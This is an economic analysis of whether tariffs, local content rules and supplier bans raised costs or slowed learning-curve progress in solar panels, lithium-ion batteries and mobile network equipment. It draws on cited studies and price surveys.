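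One argument for tariffs is that a protected industry becomes more efficient as it grows. Gerarden and colleagues tested this by comparing each location's efficiency relative to the United States with its relative output. A doubling of relative output was associated with about 9% higher relative efficiency in the same quarter. But low costs also attract production, so a comparison within one quarter can't show whether higher output raised efficiency. When the researchers used output from two quarters or a year earlier, the relationship was no longer distinguishable from zero.

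If each country had learned mainly from its own factories, those with growing industries should have pulled ahead. The result is consistent with know-how moving across borders along with the firms, but also with scale mattering little. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest local effect.

Relocation also reduced the harm from the tariffs. Gerarden and colleagues estimate that American buyers lost $6.9 billion between 2014 and 2020, and would have lost $8.3 billion if Chinese firms had not been able to move. They put the total loss, including damage from pollution that extra solar power would have avoided, at $141 billion with relocation and $177 billion without it. Most of this is the estimated harm from carbon dioxide at $190 a tonne. They treat that estimate as an upper bound, because panels that Americans did not buy may have gone to other countries.

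### How much a smaller American market could slow the curve

The tariffs on finished panels left most ways of sharing know-how open, so they could have slowed the world's progress mainly by reducing sales. The study's figures allow a rough estimate. If the 2018 tariffs raised American prices by 20%, and each 1% rise in price reduces purchases by 1.44%, then Americans bought about 23% fewer panels than they otherwise would have. The United States accounted for about 15% of world demand in 2020, so the tariffs reduced world sales by about 4%.

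If this had lasted long enough to lower cumulative world production by 4% too, Wright's law implies that panels would cost 1.4% more at a 20% learning rate and 1.9% more at 26%. The random part of solar's price change in a typical year is eight to ten times as large, so nobody could find an effect of this size in the price data. The effect by 2020 must have been smaller still, because the broad tariffs had been in force for less than three years.

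The same reasoning applies to the new price floors. pv magazine's *Section 232 minimum import prices force foreign solar to match U.S. production* (2026) reports that Intertek CEA expects cancelled projects and fewer American installations from 2027 to 2030. Even if American purchases fell by half and the country still had its 2020 share of the market, world cost would eventually rise by about 3%.

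American subsidies also outweighed the tariffs' effect on demand. Gerarden and colleagues assume that subsidies cut the effective price of panels by 40%. A subsidized buyer whose panels were 20% more expensive because of tariffs still paid 28% less than a buyer with no tariff and no subsidy. On balance, American policy in this period enlarged the world market for solar panels, though by less than it would have without the tariffs.

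Wright's law may understate the harm from lost sales if demand also determines how much firms spend on innovation. Gerarden's *Demanding Innovation* (2023) models how manufacturers decide to invest in lowering their costs. It finds that subsidies to buyers encouraged this investment, and that one country's subsidy increased the use of solar power in others because manufacturers sold worldwide. A tariff that shrinks a large market should have the opposite effect, but his later work with colleagues does not model this.

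*Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) studies how production subsidies from local governments in China affected the growth and innovation of the country's solar firms. If these subsidies paid for better technology as well as lower prices, duties designed to cancel them would also have removed some of the funding for global progress in solar technology. The amounts look modest, however. Gerarden and colleagues estimate that American tariffs cost Chinese manufacturers about $2 billion in profits over seven years.

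### What a complete split would have cost

Helveston, He and Davidson's simulation of separate national markets gives much larger numbers. In 2020 a module would have cost $877 per kilowatt in the United States instead of $424, $652 in Germany instead of $357, and $387 in China instead of $250. Multiplying each year's price gap by the number of panels installed gives estimated total savings from global supply chains of $67 billion between 2008 and 2020 (95% interval $50–84 billion), of which China saved $36 billion, the United States $24 billion and Germany $7 billion.

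The original paper estimated that a split beginning in 2020 would make modules about 20% more expensive in 2030 if installations followed recent trends, and about 25% more expensive if countries built faster to meet climate targets. The corrected paper gave a slightly wider range.

The formula for a divided market, s^(−b), shows how much of the simulated increase in 2020 comes simply from assuming that countries stop learning from foreign installations. The paper's growth rates and 2030 targets imply that in 2020 the United States had about 13% of the world's installed solar capacity, China 32% and Germany 7%. The table applies the formula to these shares, using the paper's learning rates.

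| Country | Share of world capacity, 2020 | Learning rate | Price increase from the formula | Price increase in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13% | 26% | 145% | 107% |
| Germany | 7% | 20% | 140% | 83% |
| China | 32% | 33% | 90% | 54% |

The formula gives higher figures because it assumes the countries never shared experience, whereas the simulation separates them only gradually. The remaining differences between countries come almost entirely from their learning rates and market shares, so the simulation adds no independent evidence about the effects of restricting trade.

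The results depend heavily on the learning rates, which are uncertain. If China's learning rate were 20%, like Germany's, the same loss of foreign experience would have raised China's 2020 price by about 28%, about half the simulated increase.

In the paper's appendix, Helveston and colleagues also test whether learning is national by adding each country's own cumulative installations to an equation that already includes the world's. In all three countries, the world figure remained significant and the national one was not. So prices followed global experience, including in the United States after it imposed tariffs. A variant that adds national module production finds a significant effect, but only for Germany. Neither test is strong, because there are few annual prices and several of the series rise together. The evidence still leans towards shared learning, at least during the period when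 firms could move their factories and sell to most of the world.

The simulation's other main assumption is that installations would stay the same, which would not hold if prices doubled. Gerarden and colleagues' estimate of American demand implies that a 107% price increase would reduce purchases by about 65%. Buyers who decide not to install expensive panels lose less than the full price difference, so the simulation overstates the American loss in 2020. With that demand estimate, the loss to buyers is about 60% as large. But fewer installations would also mean less national learning and therefore even higher prices, an effect the simulation leaves out. It also leaves out the cost of building whole supply chains in each country, which is why Helveston and colleagues think their projections for 2030 are probably too low.

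### Why the estimates differ so much

The event study finds American prices about 20% above other markets, while the simulation finds them 107% above what they would have been. The prices that Helveston and colleagues collected support the smaller figure as a description of what happened. In 2020 American modules cost 19% more than German ones and 70% more than Chinese ones, though the gap with China also reflects transport and other costs unrelated to tariffs.

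The two numbers measure different things. Tariffs between 2012 and 2020 made it more expensive to supply the United States from China, so firms supplied it from Vietnam, Malaysia or Thailand instead. Manufacturers with plants both inside and outside China came to dominate American imports, and they could use improvements made in one country at their factories in another. The simulation assumes that this exchange stops, along with licensing, joint research and foreign investment, which is a far more severe restriction than the American tariffs on panels.

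So the studies are compatible, since roughly speaking one concerns a regional price gap and the other a loss of shared experience. Neither can detect a worldwide slowdown in technical progress, but the calculation of lost sales suggests that any slowdown was small. It could be larger only if tariffs had reduced research spending or interrupted the flow of knowledge, and the available evidence shows neither.

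The 2026 measures could have a different effect, because a price floor that applies to every country removes the reason to move factories between foreign countries and gives firms a reason to move to the United States. The government also offers duty-free imports of equipment and materials to companies that commit to building polysilicon, ingot, wafer or cell plants there. Foreign firms that accept would bring their know-how. Intertek CEA expects few to do so, because new plants would open only between 2028 and 2030, when federal manufacturing credits begin to phase out, and because nobody knows how long the tariffs will last.

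### Did cheap silicon crowd out something better?

Some critics of Chinese industrial policy argue that subsidised Chinese production made silicon panels so cheap that it kept thin-film panels and other designs from reaching lower costs. Thin-film panels use a layer of light-absorbing material a few thousandths of a millimetre thick in place of a silicon wafer, and American firms have a sizeable share of the thin-film market. The case against tariffs assumes instead that the fall in the price of silicon panels was the best progress available.

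Wright's law makes the argument plausible. Suppose a new design has a twentieth of silicon's cumulative production and both have a learning rate of 20%. The new design then costs 2.6 times what it would with silicon's cumulative production, so to match silicon's price it must be 62% cheaper at equal cumulative production. A 25% tariff on silicon panels would reduce the required advantage to 52%. The new design would also double its cumulative production sooner than silicon, so a few years of protection might let it catch up. A tariff could then lower the cost of solar power in the long run, even though it raised prices at first.

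Helveston and colleagues cite a precedent from optoelectronics, the industry that makes components such as lasers for communication networks. A 2010 study by Fuchs and Kirchain found that when manufacturers moved production to East Asia, the existing technology became so cheap that firms largely abandoned promising new designs. But Helveston and colleagues note that many industries settle on one dominant design and then compete on manufacturing cost, with or without government intervention, and they consider the question open for solar.

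The American tariffs offer a partial test of the crowding-out argument because they exempted thin film. From 2012, thin-film makers competed against silicon panels that were subject to duties, yet silicon remained dominant. This counts somewhat against the argument, but the protection was weak. American prices were only 10–20% higher than elsewhere, in a market that made up about 15% of world demand, and thin-film makers received no such help in other countries. A design that needed an advantage of several doublings would have failed under those conditions even if its long-run cost was lower.

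Even if the argument is right, a tariff is an expensive way to act on it, because every buyer of silicon panels pays more so that a few buyers will choose the alternative. Governments could instead fund research on new designs or buy the first few gigawatts themselves, while silicon stayed cheap. Modelling by Gerarden and colleagues supports a similar conclusion about manufacturing in general. A subsidy for American panel factories improved overall welfare, whereas the tariffs reduced it, and an equally costly subsidy for panels from any country improved welfare even more.

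The new American price floors will be a stronger test of the crowding-out argument. They cover polysilicon and products made from it. Thin-film panels contain no polysilicon, so they should again be exempt. Imported silicon modules now cost over $0.40 per watt in the United States, compared with $0.07–0.25 in Europe in 2025, which gives thin-film makers far more room to compete than they had between 2012 and 2020. If their costs fall quickly as they expand over the next few years, the crowding-out argument will look much stronger than it does now.

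## Did tariffs and local content rules change the cost of batteries?

Tariffs and local content rules have made batteries more expensive in North America, but there is little evidence that they slowed the fall in cost worldwide. Unlike solar research, battery research includes a study of how individual manufacturers' costs fell as they gained experience, covering years when China steered its market towards its own makers. The study suggests that a local content rule mainly changes which firms get the experience.

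### The price rise of 2026

Manufacturers sell lithium-ion batteries as packs, groups of cells wired together in a casing with control electronics. The research firm BloombergNEF has surveyed pack prices since 2010. In its survey of 1 December 2026, the average price rose 5% in constant dollars to $117 per kilowatt-hour, only the second annual rise since the survey began. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) gives the regional prices and converts the previous year's figures to 2026 dollars.

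| Region | 2025 price per kWh | 2026 price per kWh | Change | Premium over China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | $86 | $88 | +2% | – |
| India | $117 | $121 | +3% | 38% |
| Europe | $135 | $130 | −4% | 48% |
| North America | $125 | $145 | +16% | 65% |
| World average | $111 | $117 | +5% | 33% |

These prices include transport and tariffs. IntelliNews' *Battery costs have declined by 99% in the last three decades* reports that battery prices have fallen 19% with each doubling of cumulative production since 1998. At that rate, the North American premium offsets the price decline from about 2.4 doublings.

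Part of the premium comes from differences in battery chemistry rather than trade barriers. Chinese buyers prefer lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, which contain no nickel or cobalt. According to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), LFP packs averaged $81 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, while nickel manganese cobalt (NMC) packs averaged $128. A region that buys more NMC packs pays more on average, even under free trade.

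The change in the North American premium from 2025 to 2026 is more informative than its size. In 2025 North American packs cost 44% more than Chinese ones but were still cheaper than European ones. By 2026 they cost more than packs in any of the other three regions. The North American price rose by about 14% relative to the Chinese price and by about 21% relative to the European price.

The smaller figure is the safer measure of what tariffs and local production added. Europe is a poor comparison because American policy helped lower prices there as well as raise them at home. BloombergNEF noted in 2025 that many Chinese companies had redirected exports to Europe and priced them aggressively. Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* likewise attributes the 2026 drop in European prices to competition and better access to cheap Chinese batteries.

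### What pushed the world average up

The world average price rose by about $6 and the North American price by $20, so North America could account for the whole increase only if it had nearly 30% of the weight in the average. The United States bought roughly a tenth of the world's electric cars in 2023. If North America buys 10–15% of all batteries, it contributed $2–3 of the rise, or between a third and a half.

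That may be too low, because the survey's average does not seem to follow demand closely. China accounted for 59% of new electric car sales in 2023 (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025, *Drive Down the Cost*). If China had the same weight in the survey, packs elsewhere would have to average about $159 to produce the world average of $117, and no region in the table comes near $159. If China, Europe and North America were the whole market and their weights had not changed since 2025, the only weights that fit both the world average and its rise would be 42% for China, 26% for Europe and 32% for North America, and North America would explain the whole rise.

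North America's contribution to the published average could be anywhere from a third to all of it. The Chinese price is a better guide to what batteries cost to make, and it rose by only 2%.

The price rise also differed by use. Prices of packs for stationary storage, the large batteries that serve power grids and data centres, rose 23% to $89, while prices of packs for electric cars rose 2% to $104. If storage made up a quarter of the batteries in the average, it contributed about $4 of the $6 rise. This $4 can't be added to the North American share because the two overlap, since tariffs also raised the price of storage batteries there.

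BloombergNEF attributes the jump in storage prices to unexpectedly strong Chinese demand, which left some LFP cells in short supply while materials also became more expensive. This is puzzling because *China's half-year energy storage deployments post first-ever decline to 22GW/59GWh* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Chinese installations fell in the first half of the year while overseas orders rose 83%. Chinese demand may have recovered later in the year, but foreign buyers probably accounted for much of the extra demand. BloombergNEF forecasts that global deployments will grow 45% in 2026 (Colthorpe, 2026, *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year 'growth surge' in 2026*).

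Chinese tax changes gave foreign buyers a reason to order early, which may explain some of the foreign orders. 陆's *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that China cut the value-added tax refund on exported batteries from 9% to 6% in April 2026 and will end it on 1 January 2027. China also introduced a 2% consumption tax on lithium-ion batteries in September 2026 and will raise it to 4% a year later.

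The taxes were too small to explain much of the price rise. If manufacturers passed on all of the April cut, it raised the average price of exported packs that year by about 2%, because it applied for only nine months. The consumption tax applied for four months and added at most 0.7% to the average price in China, about a third of the rise there. Together, the two changes account for roughly $1 of the $6 rise in the world average. The end of the refund will have a larger effect, since it removes twice as much as the April cut. Like the loss of the refund on solar panels, it raises the cost of Chinese exports to every country.

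### Two rises in sixteen years

The only earlier rise came in 2022, when raw materials became much more expensive. The average pack price then fell from $139 in 2023 to $115 in 2024 and $108 in 2025 (Energy-Storage.News, *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year*, 2025).

Material costs also contributed in 2026, and they are already falling. An executive at Envision, a Chinese maker of storage systems, told Yicai that lithium carbonate had dropped from a peak of about 210,000 yuan a tonne to about 80,000, enough to cut the cost of a storage system by more than 15%. Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's battery research, told Kothari that prices had peaked early in 2026 and were now falling. BloombergNEF expects the annual average to fall in 2027, although it had also expected a fall in 2026.

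McKerracher, also of BloombergNEF, gives pack prices of $1,474 in 2010 and $108 in 2025, a fall of 16% a year. The 2026 price is about 22 log points higher than it would have been if that decline had continued. One deviation of that size is weak evidence about the slope of the long-run trend, because prices in this kind of series often move away from trend and stay there.

Stoikou thinks policy and supply and demand can move prices in the near term but typically don't change their path over five or ten years. The 2022 episode supports this for raw materials. For tariffs, it is a forecaster's judgement, because steep American tariffs on batteries are too recent to have a ten-year record.

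She also expects prices to fall more slowly than in the past because the industry is maturing. This can happen even if the learning rate stays the same, because a large industry takes longer to double its cumulative production. Anyone estimating the effect of trade barriers in the coming decade will have to separate it from this slowdown.

Complete storage systems, which include power electronics as well as batteries, are forecast to get cheaper everywhere but to remain much cheaper in China. BloombergNEF forecasts 2035 prices of $41 per kilowatt-hour in China, $101 in Europe and $108 for American systems that use Chinese batteries, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply*. Europe's price is only 6% below the American one, so most of the expected gap with China must come from something other than American tariffs, such as fiercer competition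 among Chinese suppliers.

### What each doubling is worth to a battery maker

A learning rate of 19% describes how prices fell as production grew. To find out how much of that decline resulted from the growth in production, Barwick and colleagues assembled data on electric car sales, prices and subsidies from 2013 to 2020, including which company supplied each model's battery. The data covered 13 countries that accounted for about 95% of world sales.

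Carmakers and suppliers keep battery costs secret, so the researchers worked backwards from the price of the car. That price is the sum of the battery's cost, the cost of the rest of the car, the battery maker's margin and the carmaker's margin. They derived the carmaker's margin from a model of how buyers choose between cars, which shows how many sales a carmaker loses when it raises a price. They derived the battery maker's margin from a model of bargaining between carmakers and suppliers, in which the margin depends on how much each side would lose if they failed to reach a deal.

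Efficient manufacturers also sell more, so low costs might lead to experience rather than result from it. To separate the two, the researchers used differences in subsidies between countries. A supplier whose batteries went into cars sold in countries with generous subsidies gained experience faster than its rivals, for reasons unrelated to its efficiency. If experience lowers costs, that supplier's costs should also have fallen faster.

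Tariffs and local content rules did change the cost of batteries. In their latest revision, Barwick and colleagues estimate that a firm's unit costs fall 9.2% each time its cumulative output doubles, up from 7.5% in the January 2025 version. Both estimates control for industry-wide technical progress, plant size, input prices and carmakers' own experience. The earlier version reports that its estimate held up under several bargaining models and after controlling for each firm's patents.

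The raw rate is about twice as high because it includes every saving made while production was growing, whatever the cause. SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary from a Stanford research centre on China's economy, attributes 42% of the fall in battery costs to experience, 34% to industry-wide technology and the rest to factors such as chemistry, input prices and scale. The 42% share roughly reconciles the two rates. A learning rate of 9.2% corresponds to a Wright's law exponent of 0.139. If learning at that rate accounts for 42% of the fall, attributing the whole fall to production gives an exponent of 0.33 and a learning rate of about 20%, close to the 19% in the price record.

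At the lower learning rate, a trade barrier that reduces a firm's sales raises its costs less. Halving a firm's cumulative output raises its cost by 10% at a learning rate of 9.2%, compared with 23% at 19%. However, some of the industry-wide progress that the study separates out may also depend on sales, for example because revenue pays for research, so 9.2% is probably a minimum for the full effect of production on cost.

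### Whose experience counts

An earlier draft of Barwick and colleagues also estimated how much battery makers learn from each other. A battery made by a rival added only 4.4% as much to a firm's experience as one the firm made itself, and the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Small makers still got 56% of their learning from other firms, because their rivals produced so much more than they did. If the two kinds of experience add up, a firm with that percentage would make about a thirtieth of world output. The leading makers learned almost entirely from their own production.

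This evidence suggests that experience belongs mostly to firms, whereas Helveston and colleagues' simulation of separate solar markets assigned it to countries. A Korean company that builds a factory in the United States in response to a tariff brings its experience with it, so the tariff need not divide that experience.

New plants still have to regain some of the experience, though. Panasonic was Japan's largest battery maker when it opened a factory in Nevada with Tesla in 2017. The plant initially scrapped 80–90% of what it made, and it took years to bring that down to 15%. A factory that scrapped 85% of its cells would have to start nearly seven for each one it could sell, compared with 1.2 at a 15% scrap rate. Engineers have to tune hundreds of settings at each plant by experience. Moving production behind a trade barrier therefore raises costs until the new plants mature, and part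 of the current North American premium may be this temporary increase.

Subsidies in one country also benefit other countries, because battery makers' costs fall as they gain experience. SCCEI reports that purchase subsidies alone would have raised electric car sales over the period by 28%, and learning alone by 95%, but the two together raised them by 204%. More sales made batteries cheaper, which led to more sales.

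The gains from subsidies went largely to countries in the supply chain. Subsidies of $13.1 billion in the United States produced $16.5 billion in net benefits worldwide. The United States and Canada kept 49% of those benefits, and Japan and South Korea, which supplied many of the batteries, received 28%. China got only 3%, because it traded few electric cars or batteries with other countries in those years. For the same reason, it kept almost 93% of the gains from its own subsidies. Trade barriers can limit these spillovers in the same way. A country that buys only from its own makers keeps more of the benefit of its own subsidies and gets less from other countries' subsidies.

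### China's approved-supplier list

From January 2016 to June 2019, China paid purchase subsidies only for electric cars whose batteries came from an approved list of manufacturers, all of them Chinese. Under this strict local content rule, the share of models sold in China that used Chinese batteries rose from below 70% in 2016 to nearly 90% in 2019. It fell back after the government dropped the list.

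The list diverted sales from Japanese and South Korean battery manufacturers, which were more efficient at the time, to China's two largest, CATL and BYD. Chinese car buyers paid higher prices, and Chinese carmakers lost money at first. But CATL and BYD gained experience quickly, and the prices of cars with their batteries fell faster than those of cars with foreign batteries. The share of car models sold outside China that used Chinese batteries rose from almost zero in 2016 to 4% by 2019 and 11% by 2020.

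By the revised estimate, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, the United States and Canada together lost $7.64 billion. China as a whole gained, but only because of the timing. Barwick and colleagues calculate that the same list in 2021–2024 would have cost Chinese consumers more than battery makers gained.

Timing mattered because a firm that has made few batteries can double its cumulative output in a year or two of protected sales, while a firm that has already made millions needs far longer. Protection therefore adds the most learning when the protected firms are inexperienced, which is also when their batteries are the worst value for the buyers who pay for that protection.

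The study gives no evidence that the list changed the slope of the cost curve, because its model uses one learning rate for all manufacturers throughout. In the model, the list could change only how fast each manufacturer moved along the curve. In the short run, the list raised the average cost of a battery by shifting production to less efficient firms. Its long-run effect on world costs is harder to judge. Chinese makers later helped to drive prices to record lows, but they might have grown nearly as fast without the list, given the size of their home market and their specialisation in LFP. LFP's share of the world market rose from 6% in 2020, the last year of the study's data, to 40% by 2023.

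The estimates also rely on the assumption that the list affected manufacturers' costs only through their sales. If approved manufacturers received other help at the same time, such as cheap land or loans, the estimated learning effect would include some of the effect of that help.

### The American content rules

The United States tried a milder version. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered buyers a tax credit of up to $7,500 for an electric car only if set shares of the battery's minerals and components came from North America or, for minerals, from countries that have trade agreements with the United States. Congress ended the credit in September 2025.

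Under such a rule, a carmaker can pay more for qualifying batteries and keep the subsidy, which leads to new factories, or buy the cheapest batteries and lose the sales the subsidy would have brought. Barwick and colleagues note that such rules could speed up learning by concentrating production in fewer firms, or slow it by shifting production to less efficient ones.

Lost sales also reduce learning, because selling fewer electric cars means making fewer batteries. A subsidy without content rules would probably have given the world's battery makers more experience, though less of it in North American plants. It would also have favoured firms that already had a lot of experience, for which another year of sales adds only a fraction of a doubling in cumulative output.

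Later events have weakened the case that the factories would supply cheap car batteries. Kothari reports that LG Energy Solution, SK On, General Motors and Tesla have all cut their output of car batteries in the United States and turned to energy storage, where demand is stronger. The plants are still running and their engineers are still learning, but increasingly from making storage batteries rather than the car batteries the rules were meant to support.

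### Export controls on materials and technology

China has imposed most of the restrictions on supply. It has required licences to export several graphite products since December 2023. In July 2025 it restricted the transfer abroad of technology for making LFP cathodes, the part of the cell that sets its chemistry. In October 2025 it announced wider controls on advanced cells, cathode materials and graphite anodes, but in November suspended them for a year.

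There seems to be no published estimate of how these controls affected battery prices. The average pack price fell to a record low in 2025, when graphite exports had required licences for about two years, but the licensing rules did not ban exports, and overcapacity was pushing prices down. BloombergNEF's explanations for the 2026 price rise include demand, materials, taxes and tariffs, but not export controls.

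The Democratic Republic of Congo introduced export quotas on cobalt in 2025, which helped push up its price. BloombergNEF found that battery pack prices fell anyway, because manufacturers used more LFP cells, which need no cobalt, and because many had long-term contracts or had hedged against higher prices. Graphite is harder to avoid, since it is the main anode material in both LFP and nickel-based cells. Silicon anodes are the most developed substitute, but they are only beginning to reach commercial scale.

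The restriction on LFP technology might matter more, because it blocks one of the ways know-how crosses borders. A foreign company can no longer count on licensing the process from a Chinese one, and a Chinese company may need its government's permission to use the process in a foreign plant. The restriction will hardly affect most buyers, because they can still import LFP packs from China, whose producers meet nearly all the world's demand.

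American buyers are in a different position because their own government taxes the imported packs. Because of the two governments' measures, they have to pay the tariff, wait for manufacturers outside China to master LFP, or use nickel-based packs, which cost 58% more than LFP packs in 2025.

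## Did the bans on Huawei raise the cost of telecom equipment?

Bans on Huawei and ZTE, China's two big makers of mobile network equipment, have left phone companies with billions of dollars in replacement costs. We don't know whether the bans also made new equipment more expensive, because operators keep the prices they pay secret and there seems to be no independent econometric study of the effect. The case is therefore poor evidence about learning rates, but it does show what happens to buyers who lose a large supplier and to a supplier that loses many of its buyers.

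### What operators buy

A mobile network has two main parts. The radio access network, where most of the money is spent, consists of base stations, the antennas and electronics on masts and rooftops that exchange signals with phones. The core network, the part governments worry about most, is a much smaller set of servers and software that identifies users and routes their calls and data.

Operators negotiate equipment prices privately, often for thousands of sites at once. *Policy choices can help keep 4G and 5G universal broadband affordable* (2021) reviews published cost estimates, which range from about $10,000 to $50,000 per base station. A 20% price rise would be too small to detect in a range that wide.

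According to *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization*, the Federal Reserve builds a public price index from worldwide sales data collected by Dell'Oro, a market research firm. Because the index is worldwide, it can't show price gaps between regions. It also tracks each vendor's products separately, so it need not rise when a ban forces an operator to switch from a cheap vendor to an expensive one.

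Older data at least give a baseline for how fast equipment prices fell. In *Prices for Communications Equipment*, Byrne and Corrado (2015) built price series from 1963 to 2009 and found that prices for some products, including cellular systems, fell by 15–20% a year.

### Eight years of restrictions

Australia barred Huawei and ZTE from supplying its 5G networks in August 2018. In May 2019 the United States restricted what Huawei could buy by putting it on the Entity List, which stops American firms from selling to a listed company without a licence. In May 2020 the United States extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology, and it tightened the rule that August.

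Britain at first capped Huawei at 35% of an operator's radio network and barred it from the core, according to GSMA Intelligence's *Huawei's ban in the UK* (2020). In July 2020, after the American chip rule, the government banned new purchases from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027. Sweden's regulator excluded Huawei and ZTE in October 2020 and required operators to remove the two firms' equipment by January 2025.

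Other European governments moved more slowly. Germany reached a compromise with its operators in July 2024 that Ifri (2025), a French think tank, considers largely symbolic. France has postponed its deadline for less sensitive sites to 2032, according to Cullen International's *Update on 5G security measures across Europe* (2025).

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a binding EU-wide rule that would require operators to remove a supplier's equipment from key parts of their 5G networks within three years of the Commission designating that supplier as high-risk (Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026)). EU governments asked for a more flexible deadline in September. At the end of November they also dropped the plan to designate whole countries, reportedly for fear of Chinese retaliation, but regulators would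 still be able to ban individual companies (Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*).

Europe has never tried a complete ban. Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy that has long urged operators to drop Chinese vendors, estimates that high-risk suppliers still accounted for about 30% of EU networks at the start of 2026, down from about 45% a few years earlier. Nearly all of the remaining equipment was in the radio network.

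### What removal costs

The American programme is the best documented, although it covers mostly small rural operators. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecom regulator, estimated the cost at about $1.8 billion from a survey, and Congress provided $1.9 billion that December. The FCC later approved applications totalling $4.98 billion, 2.6 times that budget, partly because Congress had opened the programme to larger companies.

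The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) reports that the agency borrowed the missing $3.08 billion in March 2025. By the end of May 2026 the agency had approved claims worth $1.49 billion, and by mid-June recipients had certified that 53 of 126 projects were complete. The final cost could still be below the approved estimates.

The estimates also cover labour and disposal, so the overrun doesn't measure a rise in equipment prices. The FCC's survey of recipients gives more direct evidence. In the latest round, 35% reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier, and some complained that prices had risen since they applied. But the agency doesn't count complaints about prices separately from those about delays, and many other goods also became more expensive over those years.

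British operators gave smaller figures. In January 2020 BT expected to spend £100 million a year for five years, about 2.4% of its annual network investment, and said this was mainly planned spending brought forward. Vodafone expected to spend €200 million over five years on removing Huawei from its European core networks. Strand Consult cites both figures as evidence that removal is affordable, but they predate the July ban and reflect the milder cap. The government estimated that the full ban would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. An Assembly Research report put the cost at £18.2 billion, according to EU Reporter, but Huawei had commissioned it (Telecoms Tech News, 2020).

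Timing explains much of the disagreement. If a base station lasts ten years and the operator removes it after seven, the ban wastes about 30% of the station's cost. If the operator waits until the station is due for replacement, the ban costs only the difference between the old vendor's price and the new one's. Britain gave operators more than seven years to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks, while the Commission's draft would give operators three.

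The estimates for the EU proposal also match the interests of those who paid for them. The Commission, which wants the law, expects mobile operators to pay €3.4–4.3 billion a year for three years, or €10–13 billion in total. Seven operator groups sponsored GSMA Intelligence's *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026), which puts the mobile cost at €16–22 billion and the total, including fixed-line and transport networks, at €30–40 billion. It counts the cost of buying and installing new equipment and doesn't appear to subtract what operators would have spent anyway. A study by KPMG and the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU gives €57.4 billion for telecoms.

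### Forecasts of more expensive 5G

Several forecasts predicted that the remaining vendors would charge more. In 2019 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, expected a ban to add €55 billion to the cost of European 5G, according to *European Huawei and ZTE 5G ban would cost operators €55bn*. Huawei paid for two studies by the consultancy Oxford Economics. The first covered eight countries and forecast that 5G costs would rise by up to 30% (Advanced Television's *Study*, 2020). The second, *The economic impact of restricting competition in 5G network equipment*, covered 31 European countries and forecast that investment costs would rise by 19%, or almost €3 billion a year, and that 56 million fewer people would have 5G coverage.

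Nobody can say whether the price forecasts came true, because equipment prices are secret and most of Europe never imposed the full restriction the forecasts assumed. Global sales of radio equipment fell by about a fifth between 2022 and 2024, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro RAN market stabilized in 2025* (2026), but that fall could reflect lower prices, fewer base stations or both.

The forecasts of delay look weaker. Two of Denmark's three mobile networks used only Chinese equipment before they switched, and Strand Consult says the switch did not delay the country's 5G rollout. In a June 2026 survey by the measurement firm OpenSignal, Denmark had the fastest mobile networks of 29 European countries. GSMA Intelligence's *The State of 5G 2026* (2026) places the United States and the Nordic countries among the world's 5G leaders, along with China and the Gulf states.

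These comparisons can't show how fast the same countries would have built their networks without restrictions. Rich countries with strong operators tend to build early whatever equipment they use, and the large American carriers had little Chinese equipment to remove. Strand Consult also cites a 39-country study by the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank, which found no sign that replacing Chinese suppliers slows 5G. That study has the same problem unless it accounts for why some countries were more ready to switch.

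The newest price forecast comes from GSMA Intelligence, which expects mobile equipment to cost 24% more if the EU excludes the Chinese vendors. This is a calculation and not an observed price. It borrows a method that competition authorities use to screen mergers. When two rivals merge, some customers who leave one because of a price rise now go to the other, so raising prices becomes more profitable. In a simple version with two similar firms and linear demand,

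price rise = m × D / (2 × (1 − D))

where m is the profit margin and D is the share of one firm's lost customers who go to the other. A margin of 40% and a D of one half give a 20% rise.

A ban reduces competition as a merger does, but it also removes the banned firm's products, so the formula is only an analogy. GSMA Intelligence calls the method an indicative screening tool that leaves out new entrants, expansion by rivals and other long-term responses. Its concentration figures are easier to interpret. They imply that the EU mobile equipment market is now as concentrated as one with 3.4 equal-sized vendors, and that a ban would make it as concentrated as one with 2.1.

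Even if the 24% forecast is right, it describes a one-time increase. At the rate of decline that Byrne and Corrado found, that increase would offset 12 to 16 months of progress, and only for buyers subject to the ban.

The bans would change the slope of the cost curve only if the remaining vendors innovated less. PYMNTS's *The Huawei Question* makes the theoretical case that, with only two large rivals left, each has less reason to outdo the other, and that firms sheltered inside separate blocs may improve more slowly. Vendor market shares suggest that this has not happened worldwide, because Ericsson and Nokia still compete with Huawei in most regions.

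### Where Huawei still sells

Huawei remained the largest vendor of radio equipment in the first half of 2026, followed by Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE and Samsung. Together they had 96% of the market, according to Fierce Network's *RAN market growth continues in 2Q 2026, says Dell'Oro Group*. Outside China, Ericsson came first in 2025 and Huawei second, according to rankings from the research firm Omdia in TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn*.

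| Region, 2025 | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Ericsson | Nokia | Samsung |
| Europe | Ericsson | Nokia | Huawei |
| Asia and Oceania | Huawei | ZTE | Ericsson |
| Middle East and Africa | Huawei | Nokia | Ericsson |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Huawei | Ericsson | Nokia |

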